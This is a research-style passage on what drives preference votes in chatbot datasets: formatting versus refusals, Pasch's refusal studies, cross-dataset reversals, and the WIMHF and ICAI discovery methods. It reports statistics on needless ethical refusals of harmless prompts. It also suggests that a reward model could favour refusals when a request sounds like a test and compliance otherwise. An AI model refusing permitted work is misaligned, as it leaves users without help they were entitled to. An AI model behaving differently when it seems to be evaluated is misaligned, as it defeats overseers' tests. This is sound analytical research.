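By a rough calculation, refusals could account for about half of the Markdown effect. Explicit refusals occur in 8.8% of pairs and the Markdown feature is active in 45%, so at most about a fifth of the Markdown pairs contain a refusal. In the extreme case, every refusal faces a better-formatted reply. If refusals also lose 80% of the time, the more formatted reply would win only about 54.5% of the remaining Markdown pairs, and the effect of Markdown when both replies try to answer would be 9 points instead of 19. The true overlap must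 be smaller, but removing refusals and recalculating the Markdown effect would be an easy and useful test.

### Why the Markdown effect is larger than in style control

WIMHF's +19 also looks large compared with the estimates from style control. When the regression controls for length, the three Markdown coefficients from LMSYS add up to 0.074. If the units are standard deviations, a reply one unit ahead on all three wins 51.8% of the time and a reply one unit behind wins 48.2%, an effect of 3.7 points, or about a fifth of WIMHF's figure. Even without the length control, the LMSYS coefficients give only 10.5 points.

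Bigger differences in formatting can't plausibly close the gap. On the LMSYS coefficients, a reply would have to be about five standard deviations ahead on lists, headers and bold at once to win 59.5% of the time. But LMSYS measured relative differences, which reach their maximum when one reply has headers and the other has none.

The most likely explanation is that WIMHF controls for length but not for which model wrote each reply. This is an inference, because Movva and colleagues didn't add model scores to their regression. Without those scores, all the wins of a strong model that happens to use many headings count as evidence that voters prefer Markdown.

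The missing scores wouldn't need to differ much to produce the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that the more formatted reply in a pair comes on average from a model whose Bradley–Terry score is 0.3 higher. Adding the 0.074 for formatting itself gives a lead of 0.374, so the more formatted reply would win 59% of the time, a win-rate effect of about 18 points. Nearly all of WIMHF's figure would then be compatible with the small coefficients from style control.

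Liu's analysis gives this explanation some support. The style features had an AUC of about 0.73 in contests between models of very different strength, compared with 0.585 in close contests. One would expect this drop if stronger models also tend to write in the style that wins.

Other differences between the two methods probably contribute:

- WIMHF's Markdown feature responds to the overall look of a reply, which counts of headers and bold phrases capture only in part.
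- The WIMHF regression controls for the plain difference in word count, not the relative difference, so some of the advantage of length may remain and end up credited to Markdown.
- Movva and colleagues removed coding, mathematics and non-English prompts, and the appeal of formatting may be different in what was left.

A change in voters' tastes is a weaker explanation, even though some of WIMHF's votes are newer than those LMSYS used. The formatting coefficients that Chen and colleagues published in April 2025 convert to an effect of 3.1 points, slightly less than the LMSYS figure, and LMArena (2025) found little change in the following months.

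The refusal effect has the same weakness. Movva and colleagues suspect that the more recent models, which do better on Arena overall, refuse less often. If weaker models do more of the refusing, part of the −31 reflects their lower overall quality. But refusing less may also raise a model's ranking, because Arena voters dislike refusals. Style control would then attribute some of that advantage to the model's strength and understate the effect of refusing.

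### Refusals and formatting compared

Taken at face value, the WIMHF figures show that refusing matters more than Markdown in the pairs where each occurs, by 31 points to 19. Markdown can still rank higher once frequency is counted, because Markdown differences occur in almost three times as many pairs.

Multiplying each effect by its prevalence gives a rough measure of its weight in the dataset as a whole:

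Markdown: 0.19 × 0.45 = 0.086

Refusal: 0.31 × 0.16 = 0.050

In every 100 pairs with a clear winner, the replies differ on the Markdown feature in about 45. The more formatted reply wins roughly 26.8 of these and loses 18.2, a lead of 8.6 votes. The replies differ on the refusal feature in about 16 pairs, of which the reply that doesn't refuse wins 10.5 and loses 5.5, a lead of 5.0. A reward model trained on the whole dataset would therefore be trained on more votes for formatting than against refusals, though the votes about refusals would be more lopsided.

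This second ranking is fragile. The two products would be equal if the Markdown effect fell from 19 points to about 11. If the missing model scores account for a larger drop than that, and the refusal effect stays the same, refusals carry more weight on both measures. If the Markdown effect falls by the 3.7 points from style control, its lead shrinks to 1.7 votes in 100.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a refusal. Cautious framing has a product of 0.21 × 0.22, or 0.046. Adding that to the product for refusals gives 0.096, which is more than the figure for Markdown. This sum is too high, because it counts replies that are both cautious and unwilling twice. Still, someone who sees refusals and disclaimers as forms of the same behavior could reasonably reverse the ranking.

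The SAE keeps about four features per pair, however many ways the replies differ, so a feature's prevalence measures only how often it was among the most prominent differences. If one reply has two more headings than the other, the SAE may not record that difference when the replies also differ in tone, subject and length. A direct count of pairs with unequal formatting could therefore give a very different number from 45%.

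Neither ranking compares formatting with safety in the same pair. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the Markdown effect is a lead of roughly 0.38 and the refusal effect is a deficit of roughly 0.64. If the two simply added up, a nicely formatted refusal would trail a plain, compliant reply by 0.26 and win 44% of the time, so formatting would narrow the refusal's deficit without removing it. The 44% is a guess, because the two effects overlap, neither accounts for the strength of the models, and nobody has isolated pairs of this kind.

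When the safe reply was a refusal, Arena voters on average preferred the other reply, so there was little preference for safety that formatting could override. It is less clear whether formatting outweighs safety when a reply is meant to help but contains a dangerous mistake, like the numbered list of cleaners that recommends mixing bleach with vinegar. That list's embedding might be almost the same as a correct list's. Movva and colleagues note that text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether a reply is correct, which is why they removed questions with objective answers. None of the 22 features describes a harmful error, so Arena voters could prefer well-formatted but dangerous advice without WIMHF detecting it.

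## How the effects change with the prompt and the dataset

A chatbot may decline to explain how to hack a computer because the answer could do harm, or to give the current gold price because it has no live data. WIMHF's main refusal feature doesn't separate these cases. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) separates them in 49,938 comparisons from an earlier Arena release, each between two replies to the same prompt.

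### Refusals on Arena by reason

Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them, which matched the hand labels for 88% of the replies held back for testing. Pasch distinguishes ethical refusals, where the model declines because the request is illegal, harmful or inappropriate, from technical refusals, where it lacks the information or ability. A reply that raises a concern but still attempts the task is a disclaimer, such as one that warns against gambling and then supplies the betting formula.

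| Type of reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals did worst and almost never beat a normal reply. Voters were far more tolerant of disclaimers, so they probably disliked the refusals largely for not answering, rather than for mentioning a concern.

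When ties are excluded, as in WIMHF, ethical refusals won about 14% of their contests and technical refusals about 26%. Together they won about 20%, which would be an effect of −59 points on WIMHF's scale. That is close to the rough estimate of −56 for explicit refusals derived from WIMHF's results, and it supports the suspicion that WIMHF's −31 understates the penalty for an outright refusal. The comparison is loose because the votes come from different releases and the 20% isn't adjusted for length.

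Pasch's data also help answer a question that WIMHF left open, whether refusals lose because weaker models refuse more. His regression has a separate term for each model and adjusts for the length of both replies, their similarity to the prompt and whether the other model also refused. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, found that proprietary models on Arena gave better replies than open-source ones but also refused more often. Poor overall quality is therefore unlikely to explain most of the penalty. Plain layout could still explain part of it, because Pasch didn't include headings, lists or bold in the regression.

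The penalty for refusing looks smaller and less consistent outside paired votes. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) searched public chat logs for nearly identical risky prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, then checked whether the user sent another message. Thirteen combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, and in the other six it had no clear effect.

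Kireyev objects that Pasch's study makes no causal adjustment. This matters less for paired votes, because both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, though the replies can still differ in other ways that the regression misses. Votes and continued conversations also measure different things. An Arena voter sees a refusal next to an answer to the same prompt, which probably makes the refusal look worse. People may continue a conversation because they are annoyed, and Kireyev attributes one estimate in the opposite direction to users who retried the refused request.

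### Harmful requests and needless refusals

Pasch ran OpenAI's moderation filter on every prompt that had led to an ethical refusal, to find out whether voters were rejecting sensible refusals or needless ones. The filter flagged only 30% of the prompts. The rest included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

| Prompt behind the ethical refusal | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
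|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |
| Flagged, all categories | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Flagged as illicit | 443 | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| Flagged as hate | 41 | 17% | 44% | 39% |
| Flagged as violence | 234 | 5% | 57% | 38% |
| Flagged as sexual | 42 | 5% | 57% | 38% |

The penalty for refusing shrank for some clearly sensitive requests, but even on illicit requests, refusals lost more than twice as often as they won. On violent and sexual requests, refusals did at least as badly as on unflagged ones. The percentages for these two categories are identical, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The poor results for refusals here fit the published WIMHF examples, which all involved violent or sexual fiction.

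By these figures, about three-quarters of the votes against ethical refusals concerned prompts that the filter did not flag, so most of them were not votes for harm. Votes against refusals of flagged prompts number about 340, or 0.7% of all comparisons.

The true number could be higher or lower than 340. It could be higher because moderation filters miss a lot of harmful content. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's filter caught only 5% of the unsafe exchanges in their own dataset. Pasch's version had a category for illicit requests and presumably did better, but some of his unflagged prompts must still have been harmful. However, Pasch didn't check whether the winning replies were dangerous, so 340 may also be too high. A chatbot can answer a flagged prompt with general information or an argument against the plan, and preferring that to a refusal isn't a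 preference for harm.

Ethical refusals also won more often when they were longer or more similar to the prompt. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with a 9-percentage-point higher chance of winning, which is large compared with the average of 8%. The increase for similarity was 1.6 points. Pasch suggests that longer refusals contain reasons or alternatives, but he measured only length and similarity.

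Experiments give some support to the idea that a preference for presentation doesn't have to work against safety, because better presentation can help a safe reply as well as an unsafe one. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding explanations to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, though participants were still more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals in every condition that included refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) asked people to judge how ethically appropriate a chatbot's behavior was. The way the chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in their ratings, and the user's intent for less than 0.1%.

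### Safety and formatting in other datasets

Arena's voters aren't typical of all the people who label preference data. Movva and colleagues ran WIMHF separately on seven datasets, and the effect of refusing or complying changed direction from one dataset to another. For each dataset, the table gives one feature about refusing or complying and one about layout, with prevalence in brackets. These aren't always the features with the largest effects. A dash means WIMHF produced no clear feature of that kind.

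| Dataset | Safety or refusal feature | Effect (points) | Formatting feature | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 (16%) | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 (45%) |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 (9%) | – | – |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request | −34 (27%) | Uses prose without numbered lists or stray instructions | −12 (7%) |
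| Tulu 3 | Fulfills a request that breaks content guidelines | +10 (15%) | Has no Markdown formatting | −13 (13%) |
| Community Alignment | – | – | Uses narrative prose, not lists | −48 (16%) |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 (20%) | Gives one general answer without lists or steps | +5 (16%) |
| Reddit | – | – | – | – |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, a reply that fulfilled a harmful request won about 33% of the time against one that refused. Two similar features had effects of −30 and −21. In the Tulu 3 data, the reply that broke content guidelines won about 55% of the time. Training on one dataset would therefore have roughly the opposite effect on how a model handles harmful requests from training on the other.

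Formatting had more consistent effects. Voters or judges favored lists or Markdown on Arena, in Tulu 3 and, by a very wide margin, in Community Alignment. In Tulu 3, coherent, structured instructions, such as lists or steps, gained as much as 27 points, though that feature reflects more than layout. The evidence from PKU-SafeRLHF is weak because the feature in the table mixes lists with stray text, and another feature, for prose instead of numbered lists, had an effect of only +1. In PRISM, replies without lists were slightly favored. HH-RLHF has no formatting feature, probably because its replies are so short.

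PRISM also shows why a penalty for refusing isn't a general measure of unsafe preferences. Its largest effect, +44 points, was a preference for informative answers over refusals and brief acknowledgements. Many of its conversations were about abortion, religion and similar subjects, and participants who voted against a refusal to discuss abortion weren't asking for anything dangerous. Participants also disliked replies that asserted firm opinions, by 8 points, so they seem to have wanted a discussion with some balance.

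Each dataset had its own SAE, so the features in the table don't match exactly. Movva and colleagues therefore took twelve general features and used a language model to check for them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Several effects still reversed. Flippant jokes helped a reply on Arena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF, and an informal tone helped on Arena but had the strongest negative effect in PRISM. None of the twelve features covers compliance with harmful requests, so the evidence for reversals on safety comes from the separately discovered features. Those reversals are large enough that differences in how the features were defined are unlikely to explain them.

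### Why the effects reverse

The instructions explain much of the difference between Arena and HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF's red-teaming workers had to pick the more harmful reply, so the −14 for engaging with violent or illegal requests shows that they could recognize harm when asked to, but not which reply they would have wanted for themselves.

In the same dataset, replies that express uncertainty or deflect the question incur a penalty of 14 points. That would be hard to reconcile with the penalty for engaging if both came from a single task, but most of the comparisons were about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues let workers switch between the tasks, so personality differences between two groups of voters are a poor explanation. The dataset does reflect few people, though, since about 20 workers had produced around 80% of the data when the researchers chose whom to keep working with.

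PKU-SafeRLHF differs from Arena in its instructions to annotators and its prompts. Ji and colleagues had more than 28 annotators work with a language model to check each exchange against 19 categories of harm, such as cybercrime and animal abuse, and three levels of severity. The annotators labeled their preferences after this check, when they were already thinking about harm. Language models wrote about 78% of the prompts, under instructions to write questions that a chatbot shouldn't answer. One example is how a factory can discharge wastewater into rivers without anyone finding out. Few of these prompts would have led to the needless refusals that annoyed Arena's voters.

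Another difference is that Arena users vote on answers to their own requests. Someone who asks for a violent story and gets an apology hasn't received what they wanted, whereas an annotator reading a machine-written question about river pollution has no use for the answer. This may matter more than any difference in values between the two groups, but nobody has tested it by having Arena users judge other people's requests.

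In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) kept the prompts and replies the same but changed the judge, giving the Arena pairs from his refusal study to two language models. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o as judge and 27% with Llama 3 70B, compared with 8% among people. Some of that increase occurs because the models declared fewer ties, but the gap is still large when ties are excluded, at 38% for GPT-4o, 32% for Llama 3 70B and 14% for people. GPT-4o and people penalized technical refusals almost equally, so GPT-4o wasn't just more lenient toward unhelpful replies in general.

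These results make the Tulu 3 figure less surprising. GPT-4o labeled that dataset, and in Pasch's test it penalized ethical refusals less than people did but still voted against them more often than for them. Such a judge would likely favor compliance slightly, especially when its criteria are helpfulness and truthfulness. Replacing people with a language model may therefore weaken the penalty for refusing without creating a preference for safety.

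The most telling comparison for formatting is between Community Alignment and PRISM, which both asked participants to start conversations guided by their values. Replies lost 48 points for using prose instead of lists in Community Alignment, but gained 5 for avoiding lists in PRISM. One possible reason is that PRISM's 50-word limit on replies leaves little room for a useful list, while Community Alignment's design had no such limit.

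The Community Alignment result is also less likely than Arena's to reflect stronger models using more formatting, because a single model wrote most of the replies. The exception is the default Llama reply included on the first turn. If that reply used lists more often than the others, some of the 48 points could reflect its other qualities. At least some annotators responded to the layout itself. Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that 44% of the annotations include a written explanation, and one annotator who had asked about a bike tour wrote that "the list format helps me better read and understand the route".

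Many of the dataset's prompts ask for practical suggestions that suit a list, such as stops on a bike tour. The 48-point effect of a list shouldn't be assumed to apply to a reply about grief or a request for a short story.

### Disagreement between people

Some annotators prefer the opposite of what the average effect suggests. Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much the effect of prose varied from person to person. They gave each annotator a separate coefficient and assumed that these coefficients follow a normal distribution. The mean was −0.37, so the typical annotator preferred lists, but the standard deviation was 0.42. In a normal distribution with these values, about 19% of annotators would have a coefficient above zero, which is close to the researchers' own estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs.

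No other feature divided the annotators as much. The next largest standard deviation was 0.22, about half the size. Preferences about lists also varied with age, education and gender, so the formatting preferences found in a dataset depend partly on whom its creators recruit.

These differences partly reflect consistent personal preferences, not just careless clicking. When the researchers used up to 16 of an annotator's conversations to learn how that person felt about lists, their predictions of the same person's votes in other conversations improved by up to 1.1%. The gain is small because layout is only one of many things that affect a vote, and because most people agree with the average.

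Disagreement over format is common in other datasets. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of replies. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs with only slight preferences. The researchers then read a sample of these disagreements to identify the causes. Format contributed to 20% of the MultiPref cases and 32% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Safety contributed to 16% of the MultiPref cases and none of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one safety example, one reply listed acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and the other said there were none.

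Developers usually keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained standard Bradley–Terry reward models on these labels and found that the models favoured one response about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed. Training on every individual vote didn't solve the problem. Even if 18% of users want paragraphs, such a reward model will tend to push the chatbot towards lists for everyone. Ignoring the minority can be more serious when the disagreement is about safety, because the minority may have correctly noticed a dangerous error.

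### Conflicting signals in combined datasets

Developers often train on several preference datasets at once. Movva and colleagues warn that opposing preferences in such a mixture may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways. The figures above suggest that this is more likely to happen to preferences about safety than to preferences about formatting.

Suppose a developer combines Arena, Tulu 3 and PKU-SafeRLHF, and each contributes 1,000 pairs in which one reply refuses and the other complies. At the rates WIMHF found, the refusal wins about 345 times in Arena, 450 in Tulu 3 and 670 in PKU-SafeRLHF. Refusals would win 1,465 of the 3,000 pairs, or 49%, so a reward model that treated every refusal alike would learn almost no preference between refusing and complying. Suppose each dataset also contributes 1,000 pairs that differ in formatting, and that PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators don't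 care about formatting. The more formatted reply wins 595 times in Arena, 565 in Tulu 3 and 500 in PKU-SafeRLHF, or 55% overall. Formatting would then have a larger effect than refusal in the combined data, even though refusal has the larger effect in both Arena and PKU-SafeRLHF.

The outcome depends on the proportions of the data mixture, and a real reward model wouldn't score every refusal alike, because its score depends on the prompt as well as the reply. It can learn to give high scores to refusals of requests for poison and low scores to refusals to write a joke. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on both halves of HH-RLHF gave higher scores to help with ordinary requests and to polite refusals of harmful ones, and that larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture.

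But the labels in that mixture were mostly consistent about how to respond to harmful requests. Arena and PKU-SafeRLHF can have opposite labels for similar requests, and in those cases seeing the prompt helps the reward model much less. The model could still fit both sets of labels by using cues to a prompt's source, such as the phrasing of PKU-SafeRLHF's machine-written questions. It would then score refusals higher when a harmful request sounded like a test, and compliance higher when the same request sounded like it came from an ordinary user.

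## Why another discovery method missed the largest effects

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), a predecessor of WIMHF, also searches votes for patterns without a list of features chosen in advance. When Movva and colleagues ran ICAI on the Arena votes, none of the patterns it returned mentioned Markdown or unsafe replies. It is more likely that ICAI lost both effects somewhere between the votes and its final list than that WIMHF was wrong about them. Style control and trait ratings also found an advantage for formatting, and Pasch's counts showed how badly refusals do.

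### How ICAI gets from votes to principles

In constitutional AI, developers write down principles and a language model judges replies by them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the procedure. They start with the judgments and look for the short list of principles, or constitution, that best lets a language model reproduce them. The method has five steps:

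1. **Proposing.** A language model reads one pair of replies, learns which one won and proposes short rules that could explain the choice. By default it answers two prompts for each pair, one neutral and one that asks for bad traits in the winning reply.
2. **Clustering.** The program converts the rules into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. **Sampling.** It picks one rule at random from each group and drops the others.
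4. **Testing.** A language model goes through the pairs and decides which reply each rule favors, or that the rule doesn't apply. The program compares these decisions with the real votes.
5. **Filtering and ranking.** The program drops rules that don't help to predict votes, as well as rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of votes they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top few.

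For the question about household cleaners, the model might propose that voters prefer numbered lists, more detailed steps or dangerous advice. All of these fit the one vote it was given, and only the tests on other pairs can distinguish between them. WIMHF uses the votes last, so it never depends on finding a plausible reason for any single vote.

### The comparison on five datasets

Movva and colleagues took the ten highest-ranked features from each method on five datasets and used them to predict votes in regressions that controlled for length. The separate regressions each included one method's ten features. The joint regression included all twenty, so a feature counted only if it added predictive information that the other method's features didn't provide. The table shows how many features were statistically significant.

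| Dataset | WIMHF, separate | ICAI, separate | WIMHF, joint | ICAI, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total (of 50) | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

ICAI's significant features tended to be broad. One from Arena favored a reply that "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity". On Community Alignment, ICAI also missed specific dislikes that WIMHF found, such as a dislike of unsolicited advice about sustainability.

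This comparison comes from the WIMHF paper, and its design suits WIMHF. WIMHF ranks features by the size of their regression coefficients after controlling for length, which is close to what the comparison counts. ICAI ranks rules by net correct votes and doesn't control for length, so some of its rules may have reached the top ten because they favor longer replies, then lost significance in the regression.

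The regressions also used a language model's judgments of which reply better fit each of ICAI's written rules, but used the SAE's values directly for WIMHF's features. WIMHF's written descriptions match those values only loosely, so some of its lead may come from information that the descriptions leave out. A fairer test would have a language model apply both sets of descriptions.

Still, the researchers used the original ICAI code and settings, and they report the same pattern with lists of five features, ICAI's default length. ICAI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where all eight of its significant features survived the joint regression, while WIMHF's fell from eight to four. Several of WIMHF's features for that dataset describe some form of help with a harmful request, so a few well-worded rules about harm could have made some of them redundant. ICAI may do best where annotators follow explicit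 criteria, because a written rule can then come close to the one they used.

### Where Markdown and refusals could have dropped out

The 10% filter can't have removed Markdown, since WIMHF found a difference in Markdown in 45% of Arena pairs. But it could have removed a rule about refusing if the language model read the rule literally, because only 8.8% of pairs contained an explicit refusal. WIMHF's two features about sexual content were also below the threshold, with prevalences of 8% and 9%. A filter meant to remove overly specific rules could therefore remove most rules that would reveal a preference for unsafe replies.

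The ranking creates a different problem, because it favors rules that apply almost everywhere. A rule's score per 100 pairs is 100 times the strength measure from *Feedback Forensics*:

net votes = 100 × relevance × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Here accuracy is the share of relevant pairs in which the rule predicts the winner. Suppose, for illustration, that a vague rule such as "gives a more helpful and complete answer" applies to 90% of pairs and is right in 56% of those. For every 100 pairs, it would predict 50.4 votes correctly and 39.6 incorrectly. The table compares this rule with the two large Arena effects from WIMHF.

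| Rule | Applies to | Right | Net votes per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule (invented figures) | 90% | 56% | 10.8 |
| Prefers more Markdown | 45% | 59.5% | 8.6 |
| Prefers the reply that doesn't refuse | 16% | 65.5% | 5.0 |

The vague rule comes first, although it is the least accurate of the three and would tell a developer almost nothing.

WIMHF gives prevalence less weight because it ranks features by their coefficients after rescaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1. If a feature's values were −1, 0 and 1, this would amount to multiplying its effect on the Bradley–Terry scale by the square root of its prevalence. Markdown would score 0.38 × √0.45, or about 0.26, and refusal 0.64 × √0.16, also about 0.26. The vague rule would come last, at 0.24 × √0.90, or 0.23. The two methods can therefore rank features differently from the same votes, even if neither makes a mistake.

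One vague rule takes only one place in a list of ten, so the ranking could remove Markdown only if many such rules scored well. This can happen because ICAI scores each rule separately, without penalizing overlap. If "more detailed" scores well, "more descriptive" and "more thorough" usually will too. ICAI has an optional final step that groups similar rules, but Findeis and colleagues don't make it part of the basic procedure.

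In a real example from *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ranked the same candidate rules for AlpacaEval in two ways. ICAI's usual ranking included several near-duplicate rules about detail and put a rule favoring lists tenth. The alternative added one rule at a time, choosing whichever most improved the predictions of the rules already chosen, and put a rule favoring bullet points second. This criticism comes partly from ICAI's own developers, since Findeis is a coauthor of the paper.

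They repeated the exercise with ICAI+, a revised version that discards weak candidates early and rewrites middling ones using pairs where they succeed and fail. The alternative ranking put bullet points and numbered steps sixth. The usual ranking had no rule about lists in its top ten, although its first rule mentioned correct syntax and formatting, and five of the ten favored examples or specific details. A developer who read only the usual ranking could easily overlook the preference for lists.

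Prediction accuracy wouldn't have revealed the omission, because one list of principles can predict votes about as well as another and still leave out something important. Averaged over three datasets and six language models, a simple majority vote among the original ICAI rules predicted 62.7% of new votes with the usual ranking and 61.5% with the alternative.

However, the ranking probably explains only part of why ICAI missed Markdown on Arena. WIMHF's 8.6 net votes come from a regression that holds length constant. ICAI doesn't adjust for length, so a Markdown rule's score would also include votes that went to longer replies. In *Feedback Forensics*, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17 on Arena, or 17 net votes per 100. A rule with that score should rank above most vague ones. Refusing had a strength of −0.05, which matches the 5.0 in the table, so the ranking explains the missing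 refusals much better.

Perhaps a clear formatting rule would have ranked high, but ICAI never tested one. The model proposes rules from a single pair, so it has no way to identify which differences recur in thousands of others. A well-formatted winner usually has other virtues that the model could cite instead, such as more detail or a clearer order. *Open Problems* found that ICAI's candidate rules are often either so narrow that they almost never apply or so broad that they leave the decision to the model applying them. On Arena, the median selected rule applied to fewer than 7% of the training pairs in the runs for five of the six language models. Under ICAI's default settings, the 10% filter would remove many of these narrow rules and leave the broad ones.

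Language models may also be biased toward respectable reasons. *From Weights to Words* (2026) found that models asked to explain a choice in writing reliably give reasonable explanations suited to the subject. Such explanations help in working out what a sensible person wanted, but they are less helpful in an audit, where the pattern worth finding may be unreasonable, such as a vote for bold type or for gore. ICAI's second prompt, which elicits bad traits, should partly counteract this. Findeis and colleagues evidently knew about the problem of generic answers, because another prompt they wrote, for studying individual Arena users, forbids rules such as "select the more useful sample".

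A broad rule can also account for an unsafe preference without revealing it. In Movva and colleagues' published examples, one chatbot wrote the disturbing story the user wanted and the other declined. The rule about addressing the request "with creativity and clarity" fits the winning replies, which told the story. ICAI may therefore have attributed some of the votes against refusals to this harmless-sounding rule. This is a guess, but anyone with ICAI's pair-by-pair decisions could check it by looking at which reply ICAI chose under that rule when one of the two was a refusal.

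A possible remedy is to show the model several pairs at once, but Findeis and colleagues got mixed results when they tried groups of five. The model's agreement with AlpacaEval votes that they had reversed rose from 66% to 72%, but its agreement with the votes in one of their artificial datasets fell from 84% to 69%.

Random sampling could have removed a formatting rule even if the model had proposed it. Suppose "uses headings and bold text" is grouped with "is well organized" and "is easy to follow", and a quarter of the group's rules explicitly mention formatting. Because ICAI picks one rule at random from each group to test, it has a 75% chance of picking one that doesn't mention formatting. With three such groups, the chance of testing no formatting rule is 42%. Findeis and colleagues warn that with too few groups, "good principles may never be tested". But so many Arena pairs differ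 in formatting that at least one group would probably consist mainly of formatting rules.

The results also vary from run to run. Principles favoring wordy or redundant replies appeared in three of six ICAI runs on AlpacaEval. In *Open Problems*, two language models produced very different constitutions for PRISM, one about relationships and character and the other about practical advice. Their predictions were still about equally accurate, at 65.7% and 66.0%. Movva and colleagues report one set of results per dataset, so another run might have included Markdown.

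To identify the cause, researchers would need the candidate rules ICAI had at each stage, along with their scores. If a Markdown rule was tested but ranked twentieth, the ranking caused the miss. If the model proposed a Markdown rule that was never tested, random sampling removed it.

### What ICAI found when people searched its candidates

ICAI can find a preference for formatting on Arena, as Findeis and colleagues showed when they used it to search for biases. They drew 500 pairs from Arena and 500 from PRISM and tested 400 candidate rules. They then read through the candidates and picked those that looked like undesirable biases, rather than taking the top-ranked ones. Finally, they tested the selected rules on about 13,000 pairs, including 5,115 from Arena.

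On Arena, a rule favoring numbered lists applied to 45.5% of pairs and was right 62.3% of the time. A rule favoring overly long replies applied to 97.1% of pairs and was right 57.1% of the time. Their net scores are 11.2 and 13.8 votes per 100 pairs. As in the invented example above, the less accurate rule ranks higher because it applies to almost every pair.

Another tested rule shows how a badly worded principle can hide a preference. It favored the reply that is "more concise and structured", and on Arena it was right only 42.9% of the time. The rule applied to 95.5% of pairs, so the language model was probably judging mostly by length, and voters' dislike of short replies outweighed their liking for structured ones. The low score is therefore not good evidence that voters dislike structure. ICAI would normally discard a rule that is wrong more often than right, and the reference to structure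 would be lost with it.

On PRISM, WIMHF found that replies without lists did slightly better, but in the search, the numbered-list rule was right 71.6% of the time in the 17.7% of pairs where it applied. Length may explain part of the disagreement, since WIMHF controls for it and ICAI doesn't. WIMHF's feature also covers more than lists, because it describes a single general answer without steps. Whether PRISM participants preferred lists is unsettled, and the small effect from WIMHF shouldn't count as evidence that they disliked lists.

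The search was less informative about safety. None of the published rules is about refusing or complying with harmful requests. The closest rule, which favors neutrality over information, agreed with voters 40.8% of the time on Arena, so voters tended to choose the more informative reply. Findeis and colleagues caution that a constitution without harmful principles is not evidence that the votes are free of harmful biases. They expect the method to detect style preferences better than subtler social biases that affect few pairs, and a preference for unsafe replies also affects only a small part of the data.

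The success with lists depended both on ICAI and on the people who read hundreds of rules and recognized which ones mattered. Another group might have chosen differently. Even so, having a person read 400 candidate rules is a far better way to look for problems than using a default list of five.

### What WIMHF misses

WIMHF did best on Arena, where its features achieved 93% of the reward model's gain over guessing. They achieved 77% on PRISM but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so they miss most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF.

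One plausible reason is that WIMHF gives each feature a single weight regardless of the prompt. A reward model can score a refusal according to the request, but WIMHF averages over all requests, so a strong and sensible preference could look weak. Adding the prompt to the embeddings might not help, because a regression that adds up fixed weights is poorly suited to a preference that reverses from one prompt to the next. If this explanation is right, WIMHF is weakest at measuring whether voters reward appropriate refusals, which is the most important question for safety.

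Some of the loss occurs before the SAE is applied. Averaged over the five datasets, a regression on all 1,536 embedding differences achieved 77% of the reward model's gain, compared with 67% for the SAE features. Compressing the embeddings into 32 features therefore lost about 10 percentage points, and the other 23 were missing even with the full embeddings. WIMHF also loses the features it can't describe reliably, which were half of the 32 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

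*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) measured how much is lost by making features readable. It applied WIMHF's SAE design to 27,734 pairs from Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment, with three language models as judges. For comparison, it trained a network directly to predict the judges' choices, then reduced that network's internal values to 32 features.

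| Method | Features with a reliable description (of 32) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| WIMHF's SAE | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| SAE with 128 features, keeping the 32 most predictive | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
| SAE on the trained network | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

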